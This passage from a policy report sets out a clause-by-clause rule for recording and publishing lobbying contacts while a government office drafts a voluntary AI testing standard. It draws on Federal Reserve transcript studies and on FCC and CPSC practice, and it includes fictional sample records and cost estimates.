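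European law is less protective of drafts. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court annulled Parliament's refusal to release the fourth column of trilogue tables, where negotiators record their provisional compromises. Parliament had argued that publication during the talks would expose it to outside pressure. The court held that such pressure was a normal part of lawmaking, and that a refusal needed evidence of a serious and reasonably foreseeable effect on the decision.

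Candour justifies an exception for officials' internal advice and for tentative opinions they express in a meeting, but not for what the visitors asked for, the evidence they gave or the documents they handed over. The exception also shouldn't cover officials' promises. If an official tells Larkfield that the retesting clause will be dropped, Larkfield can start planning for that, and its competitors and critics should know as well.

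### What changed when a central bank published its transcripts

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had long recorded meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members believed no full record survived, but in 1993 they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare how members spoke before 1993, when they didn't expect publication, with how they spoke afterwards.

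In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage searched transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings for spoken disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. They did not rely on formal votes because members who objected in discussion often voted with him anyway. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, when the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts. This fits Meade and Stasavage's theory that people who care about their reputations avoid going on record against the majority.

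In a simple before-and-after comparison, other changes can look like effects of publication. The economy was different after 1993, for example, and in 1994 the committee began announcing its decisions straight after meetings. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to isolate the effect of publication. They used software to sort what members said during Greenspan's chairmanship into topics, then compared how the speech of newer and longer-serving members changed. Newer members had more of a reputation to build, so publication should have affected them more, while a change in the economy should have affected everyone.

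They found that newer members conformed more and took less part in the back-and-forth of debate, but also came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the economy. To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how much each member's topics reappeared in what colleagues said later. Newer members became more influential in the discussion after 1993, which suggests that better preparation outweighed conformity. This doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

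These results apply only partly to contact records. The committee published every word of a debate among decision-makers, while a contact record summarises what an outsider told officials. A lobbyist arrives with a position that an employer has already approved, so disclosure would suppress less spontaneous doubt. The improvement in preparation might carry over more easily, since a company that expects rivals to read its figures has a reason to check them. Nobody has tested this for AI standards.

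The studies are more relevant to what officials say in meetings. A junior engineer who expects her questions to be published under her name may stop asking them, much as newer committee members became more cautious. A long delay might not reassure her, because the members became cautious even though publication was five years away. Leaving her name off the remark would protect her better than delaying the record.

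### Ways to publish part of a record

Officials rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They have four main tools for releasing part of a record.

| Tool | What the public gets | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed annex | The record, with sensitive facts moved to a separate file | Model weaknesses, test results, customer names | Officials or companies may move the argument into the annex too |
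| Delayed release | Everything, but later | Facts that lose their sensitivity, such as a release date or a repaired flaw | Critics can't reply if the drafting window has closed |
| Names without content | The participants, the date and perhaps the outcome | Meetings where even the topic is secret | Nobody can answer the argument |
| Independent reviewer | Whatever someone outside the drafting team decides is safe | Disputes over any of the three grounds | Slow, unless the reviewer has a deadline |

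A closed annex is usually the best of these because outsiders still get the argument in time to answer it. Closed nuclear meetings take a similar approach to attendance by admitting some people with a clearance. Officials should state in the public part that an annex exists, how long it is and which exception covers it, much as in a Vaughn index. Otherwise, readers can't tell a short conversation from a long one whose record has mostly been removed.

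A government that publishes only names and outcomes can do so very quickly. On 3 December 2026, members of the White House AI task force met six companies to discuss carrying out September's accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House named the companies the same day and listed what they had agreed to do, including hiring an external auditor by 31 December and setting minimum internal standards by 31 January. It had released far less about the August briefing on the framework. But the December statement doesn't show whether any company had asked for a later date or a weaker audit, and it gives only the government's account of what the companies agreed to.

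Delay is most useful when paired with an early summary. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee now publishes minutes three weeks after a meeting and the full transcript after five years. The minutes set out the arguments but don't name who made most of them. An AI agency could publish a short record within days and release the annex later, once developers had fixed the weaknesses it describes. Each annex needs a fixed date or event for its release, because otherwise publication depends on someone remembering to request it.

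The reviewer matters most when the people deciding what to withhold would be embarrassed by publication. American judges can read disputed records in private, Britain's Information Commissioner can order disclosure, and the European Ombudsman can inspect files and recommend disclosure. All of them normally act after a refusal, which is too late for a 60-day project. A reviewer for an AI standard would need a security clearance, enough technical knowledge to recognise a real danger, and a deadline of a few days. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the names, the date and the clause discussed should still be published.

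### Talks that move out of the record

Strict disclosure rules may push officials to talk where the rules don't apply. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 opened the meetings of American multi-member commissions to the public. In 1995 a committee of the Administrative Conference of the United States reported that commissioners avoided real debate in those meetings by voting on paper, talking in pairs or sending messages through their staff. The act applies only when enough members meet to take official action, so two commissioners could often talk without breaking it. The evidence was mostly testimony from people who disliked the law, but their account is plausible because the law was so easy to avoid.

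Messages on private devices can also escape disclosure rules. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared unconstitutional the Presidential Records Act, which requires the White House to preserve its papers. According to Law&Crime's *Judge blocks Trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*, Judge John Bates found a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying with the act, including for electronic records on personal devices, and ordered White House staff to follow it. His order did not bind the president or vice president personally, so if a developer's chief executive texts the president about a draft standard, the order may not ensure that the message is preserved.

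Contractors can hold important records too. The Pentagon hired the non-profit MITRE to lead Project Meridian, a review of military technology whose co-leaders include Elon Musk. In November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the preservation of the project's emails, text messages, drafts and meeting notes, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The Pentagon had promised to keep its own records, but the judge noted that MITRE's retention policies had not been disclosed to the court. A government that hires consultants to help draft an AI standard should require them by contract to keep and hand over records.

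Nobody knows how much lobbying would move to unrecorded conversations under a stricter AI disclosure rule, because such conversations are hard to count. That risk is a reason to define contacts by subject rather than channel, to keep reporting quick enough that following the rule takes less effort than avoiding it, and to protect genuine secrets. A developer that can describe a model's weakness in a confidential annex has less need to raise it off the record.

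Officials can also reduce the reward for speaking off the record by refusing to rely on any fact or request that hasn't been recorded. A company could still speak privately to a minister, but the drafting team would need a recorded reason before changing the text. This safeguard can't prevent the team from inventing a reason, but they would have to defend it in public against critics who could test it.

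## A disclosure rule worked out for one standard

Suppose a government office has 90 days, from 1 April to 29 June 2027, to write a voluntary testing standard for frontier models. It expects about 80 outside contacts: 35 with developers, 20 with advocacy groups, 15 with academics and 10 with foreign officials. No statute governs how the office consults, but its head can issue the rule below on the first day, as an instruction to staff and a condition for outsiders who want to take part.

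### The rule, clause by clause

The rule permits private contacts and requires a record of each one, as the FCC does in most of its rulemaking. The FCC bans such contacts in proceedings it classes as "restricted". A ban is easier to enforce, but this office would lose the evidence that only developers have.

Several clauses borrow from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. Part 1012—Meetings Policy* (1981) requires CPSC staff to write up their meetings with outsiders on any non-trivial matter likely to come up for decision.

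> 1. Scope. This rule applies from the moment anyone in government asks an outsider what the standard should say, or shows an outsider part of it. It ends when the office publishes the final text. Questions about the timetable don't count.

The CPSC's policy covers "a regulatory or policy decision", so it applies to texts that aren't binding and to talks before any proposal exists. It exempts questions about progress. The main alternative is to start disclosure when the office publishes a first draft, which is when the FCC's duty usually begins. Officials could then try out rough ideas without paperwork, but the public would never learn who had shaped that draft.

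> 2. The rule covers everyone on the drafting team, whatever their grade, including consultants. It also covers ministers, their political advisers and the head of the office. An outsider is anyone outside government, or an official from another department or country who argues for what a company or group wants.

The CPSC's rule covers every employee, including commissioners. It treats other federal officials as outsiders only when they advocate for an outside party, and it exempts talks with foreign governments about cooperation unless the foreign officials are advocating for a constituency. British departments normally don't disclose meetings with foreign governments, according to the Cabinet Office. Some officials would prefer the British approach, because a foreign testing institute might stop sharing unpublished results if every talk led to a public record. Clause 2 exempts those technical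 talks, but officials have to notice when a foreign colleague starts making a company's argument.

> 3. Channels. A contact counts whether it happens in a meeting, by phone, by email or message, or through a marked-up draft. Anyone who receives a message about the standard on a personal device forwards it to the office the same day.

CPSC staff must summarise phone calls as well as meetings. The policy encourages them to end a call and insist on a scheduled meeting, or on a letter if the caller can't afford to come. According to WiredGov, a committee of British MPs suggested a stricter rule for messaging apps in 2024, under which the government would block them on official devices unless it made lobbying through them transparent. A block is easier to enforce than a duty to forward messages, but it doesn't affect personal phones.

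> 4. Content. Each record gives the date, who asked for the contact, and who took part, with their employers or clients. It also gives the clause discussed, the change sought, the reasons and data offered, and anything officials promised or decided. It includes every paper shown or sent and a link to the organisation's funding declaration.

The form follows the blank log in CPSC's *Agency Meetings Policy* (2019), which has spaces for the people on each side, a summary and any papers received. CPSC summaries must also describe decisions and conclusions, so they can show the officials' side of a conversation. FCC memos may leave that side out. The duty to set out data and arguments comes from the FCC. For a workshop with many organisations, the office could publish one summary or a recording, as the FCC's rule in the eCFR allows.

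Someone who only wants to see which groups get access might prefer the short British format, which takes a few minutes to fill in and is easy to sort.

> 5. Deadline. The outsider files the record by the end of the second working day, and the office publishes it at once. If the outsider is a foreign official or an organisation with fewer than ten employees, the office writes the record instead. Any draft shown to an outsider goes online the same day. After Friday 11 June, the office accepts only written replies to points already on file, unless it asks for information itself. It then publishes the record the same day.

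The two-day limit and the quiet period come from the FCC, whose staff also write up important talks with members of Congress and other agencies. The duty to share drafts comes from the FDA. Ending meetings on 11 June gives critics 14 days to respond to the last ordinary record.

The CPSC allows 20 calendar days for a meeting summary, which gives staff more time to get it right. The delay matters less there because the CPSC normally announces meetings a week ahead and lets the public watch. With a 20-day lag and no public meetings, this office would have to stop taking contacts on 26 May to leave critics the same 14 days.

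> 6. Exceptions. The office may withhold only unfixed weaknesses, ways to trigger a dangerous capability, test questions, classified information, trade secrets and whistleblowers' identities. It must put these in a closed annex. The public record must state the annex's length, the reason it is closed, and a date for opening or reviewing it.

The grounds follow from the earlier discussion of security, trade secrets and candour. The CPSC supplies a way to test a claim of secrecy. A company that wants a closed meeting must describe the information and say why it is proprietary. It must also confirm that:

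- it has never released the information to anyone outside a confidential relationship
- the information isn't in public filings
- the information isn't common knowledge in the industry, or easy to work out
- the person making the claim has authority to make it

Developers could answer the same questions when they ask for an annex. They would file the public version at the same time as the full one, as the FCC requires. The British alternative is to leave out the whole meeting when a freedom of information exemption applies. That reduces the risk that a hurried official publishes a secret by mistake, but readers can't tell whether a meeting was left out or never happened.

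> **7. Checking.** The officials who took part correct the record within two working days. A records officer outside the drafting team collects a weekly statement from everyone the rule covers, including those who had no contacts, and compares the statements with calendars. A security-cleared reviewer from outside the office rules on each annex within three working days.

FCC staff can demand corrections, and British departments must enter "Nil Return" for a minister with no meetings. A Cabinet Office team reviews departments' draft returns but can only advise, and the minister or the minister's private secretary gives final approval. A government could instead give all the checking to an ombudsman or ethics watchdog. Outsiders would probably trust the results more, but the watchdog might spend much of the 90 days finding people with the right clearance and technical knowledge.

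> 8. Breach. The drafting team may not rely on a contact that has no complete record. The office lists late and missing records on its public page and names whoever is responsible. After two breaches, an organisation may make only written submissions, and an official leaves the team.

Refusing to meet offenders resembles the British ethics watchdog's proposal to refuse meetings with unregistered lobbyists. The usual alternative is a fine, and Spotlight on Corruption lists maximums of €50,000 in Germany and €60,000 in Austria. A fine can still hurt a company that has already got the change it wanted and no longer cares about losing access. But the office would need a law to impose fines, and these amounts are small for a large developer. For officials, Spotlight on Corruption suggests that permanent secretaries could lose their bonuses if their departments' disclosure returns are poor.

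### Three sample records

All the people and organisations in these records are fictional. The first is a routine meeting with a developer.

> Record 23, filed on 22 April, covers a video meeting held on Tuesday 20 April 2027 at Larkfield AI's request. Ruth Ferrand, head of policy, who was at the trade ministry until March 2026, and Tomas Illy, head of model testing, attended for Larkfield. Helen Marsh, head of the drafting team, and test engineer 2 attended for the office. Clause 7 gives outside testers 30 working days with a model before release, and Larkfield asked for this to be cut to 15. It said that outside testers found 41 faults in its last three releases, 36 of them in the first 15 working days, and that the longer period would delay each release by three weeks. The officials asked how serious the other five faults were, and Larkfield will reply in writing by 27 April. The officials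 made no promise about the clause. The papers were four slides and a page of replacement wording, and nothing was withheld. The funding declaration is linked.

An advocacy group reads the record and answers it a week later. It has four employees, so the office writes up its submission.

> Record 28 covers a letter that Joan Petrie, director of Citizens for Tested AI, emailed to Helen Marsh on Tuesday 27 April 2027. The office wrote this record and the group confirmed it on 29 April. The group wants clause 7 to keep 30 working days and to make developers publish how long testers had the model. It argues that Record 23 counts faults but not how serious they were, and that testers in two published evaluations found the worst fault in the fifth week. Officials acknowledged the letter. The papers are the three-page letter and both evaluations, with nothing withheld. The group declared €60,000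 in funding in 2026 from a founder of Ostrey Labs, a developer.

The group's argument is useful because it shows that the number of faults may be the wrong measure. Readers can also see that a founder of one of Larkfield's competitors helps fund the group, though that doesn't make the evaluations wrong. Two weeks later, that competitor gives officials a security briefing.

> - Record 41. Meeting in a secure room, Wednesday 12 May 2027, at the office's request. Filed 14 May.
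> - For Ostrey Labs: Karim Osei, head of security. For the office: Helen Marsh; test engineer 1; an adviser from the intelligence service.
> - Clause 9: the office publishes its cyber test questions a month before each test.
> - Change sought: keep the questions secret.
> - Reasons and data: a developer could train a model to pass published questions without making it safer. Ostrey described a case from its own testing (annex).
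> - Officials' response: the officials agreed to redraft clause 9. The new wording will go online on 17 May.
> - Closed annex: six pages are closed because they describe an unfixed weakness in a current model. The reviewer approved the closure on 18 May. The annex opens when Ostrey has fixed the weakness. If it is still closed on 12 November, the reviewer will look at it again.
> - Funding declaration: linked. It includes the founder's gift to Citizens for Tested AI.

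Outsiders can dispute the case for secret questions without seeing the annex. An academic, for example, might argue that nobody can check the quality of secret questions and propose publishing them after the test. The record also includes what officials promised, so other developers learn of the coming change only two days after Ostrey does.

### What the rule would cost

The best cost figures come from the FCC, which has to justify its paperwork to the White House budget office. Its *Section 1.1206, Permit-but-Disclose Proceedings* (2017) estimates that each filing takes 45 minutes and costs the lobbyist $37.50. The FCC expected 34,500 filings a year and allowed 3,250 staff hours to process them, at a cost of about $126,000, or less than six minutes and less than $4 of staff time per filing. It still used the 45-minute figure in 2023.

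These are the agency's own estimates, and it gives no sign of having timed anyone. The model rule also asks for more than an FCC memo does. The calculation below therefore uses more cautious assumptions:

- Writing a record takes two hours. Outsiders write 60 of the 80 records, and the office writes the other 20, for ten foreign officials and ten small groups.
- Officials spend 30 minutes reviewing each record.
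- Fifteen per cent of records, or 12, need redaction, and each takes the office three hours.
- The records officer spends four hours a week on checks for 13 weeks.
- Everyone's time costs $100 an hour, including overheads.

The office therefore spends 40 hours writing, 40 reviewing, 36 redacting and 52 on weekly checks, for a total of 168 hours. Outsiders spend 120 hours. The table shows the effect of doubling the main assumptions.

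| Assumption | Office hours | Outsiders' hours | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 168 | 120 | 288 | $28,800 |
| Writing takes four hours | 208 | 240 | 448 | $44,800 |
| Review takes an hour | 208 | 120 | 328 | $32,800 |
| 30% of records need redaction | 204 | 120 | 324 | $32,400 |
| All three | 284 | 240 | 524 | $52,400 |

Writing time matters most. The office can reduce it, as the FCC does, by letting people cite an earlier record instead of repeating an argument. The office's 168 hours are about 3.5% of the working time of a ten-person drafting team over the 90 days. If all three assumptions double, the share rises to about 6%.

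The number of contacts is also a guess. In *Who's in the room?*, Ryan (2026), an Australian member of parliament, counts 46 lobbyists working for Anthropic in Australia alone. She can't say whom they met, because federal ministers there don't have to publish their diaries. If this office had 160 contacts instead of 80, the total would again be 524 hours, since everything except the weekly checks would double. The European Commission's system is much larger, and *Who has the Commission had meetings with* (Trindade Pereira, 2025) reports 5,813 disclosed meetings with lobby groups in about four months.

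Without a rule, officials still have to answer freedom of information requests. A British department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time. The office's 168 hours equal seven requests at that limit, and campaigners sent 40 requests to study a single British policy on data centres. Most requests take far less than 24 hours, so publishing records may not save money, but the two costs are of a similar order.

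The table leaves out any loss of candour and any evidence developers withhold because they dislike the rule. These losses could outweigh the burden of the paperwork, but nobody has measured them for AI standards.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Officials can publish meeting records on time without revealing what was discussed. In July 2025 the British minister Pat McFadden met the defence company Babcock "To discuss government priorities", according to a Cabinet Office (2025) file. The Cabinet Office's own guidance is that departments should avoid vague descriptions. In *Clear as mud*, Spotlight on Corruption found that half of senior officials' meetings at the Department for Business and Trade had only general descriptions, including 16 "introductory meetings". The department had redacted another 14 altogether.

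Longer formats can fail in the same way. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns on lobbying, describes published European Commission minutes that consisted of a single 25-word paragraph, while officials kept fuller minutes confidential. In Britain, researchers working for the ethics watchdog found significant gaps where officials had left out entire meetings known from other sources, according to Local Government Lawyer.

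The records officer can look for most of these problems while the office is still drafting. Each sign of a problem can have an innocent explanation, so the officer should ask about it before accusing anyone.

| Sign | Check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or vague subject lines | Ask someone outside the office to read ten records and name the clause and the change sought | The outsider asked for no change |
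| Entries bunched after the text is final | Compare the date of each contact with the date its record appeared, every week | Replies and invited talks came in the last days |
| Papers cited but not filed | List every document that the records and drafts mention, and try to open it | The paper is in an annex that the record should have mentioned |
| Text that changes with no recorded contact | Compare each draft with the one before, and ask for the source of each substantive change | Officials thought of the change themselves |
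| Known meetings missing | Compare the records with calendars, visitor logs, news reports and lobbyists' own reports | The meeting concerned one model and not the standard |
| Public records thinner than private notes | Have the reviewer read officials' own notes of five contacts beside the published versions | The notes contain only officials' own opinions |
| More or longer annexes | Count them, and have the reviewer look for arguments that belong in public | Drafting has reached the security clauses |

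Under this rule, every record of an ordinary contact should be online by 15 June. If ten more records appeared in July, even complete ones would be too late for critics to respond to.

Unexplained changes are the hardest to judge. Suppose the final standard gives outside testers 20 working days. Larkfield asked for 15 and Citizens for Tested AI wanted 30, so officials could easily have chosen 20 as a compromise. But suppose the standard also exempts models that a company uses only internally, and no record mentions this exemption. Officials may have had a good reason for it, or someone may have asked for it in a call that nobody wrote up.

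To make this check possible, the office should publish a list of substantive changes with each draft. For each change, officials would give a reason and either the record number of the contact that prompted the change or the label "office's own". If that label suddenly becomes common in the last draft, the reviewer should pick several of those changes and ask to see the working notes and emails behind them.
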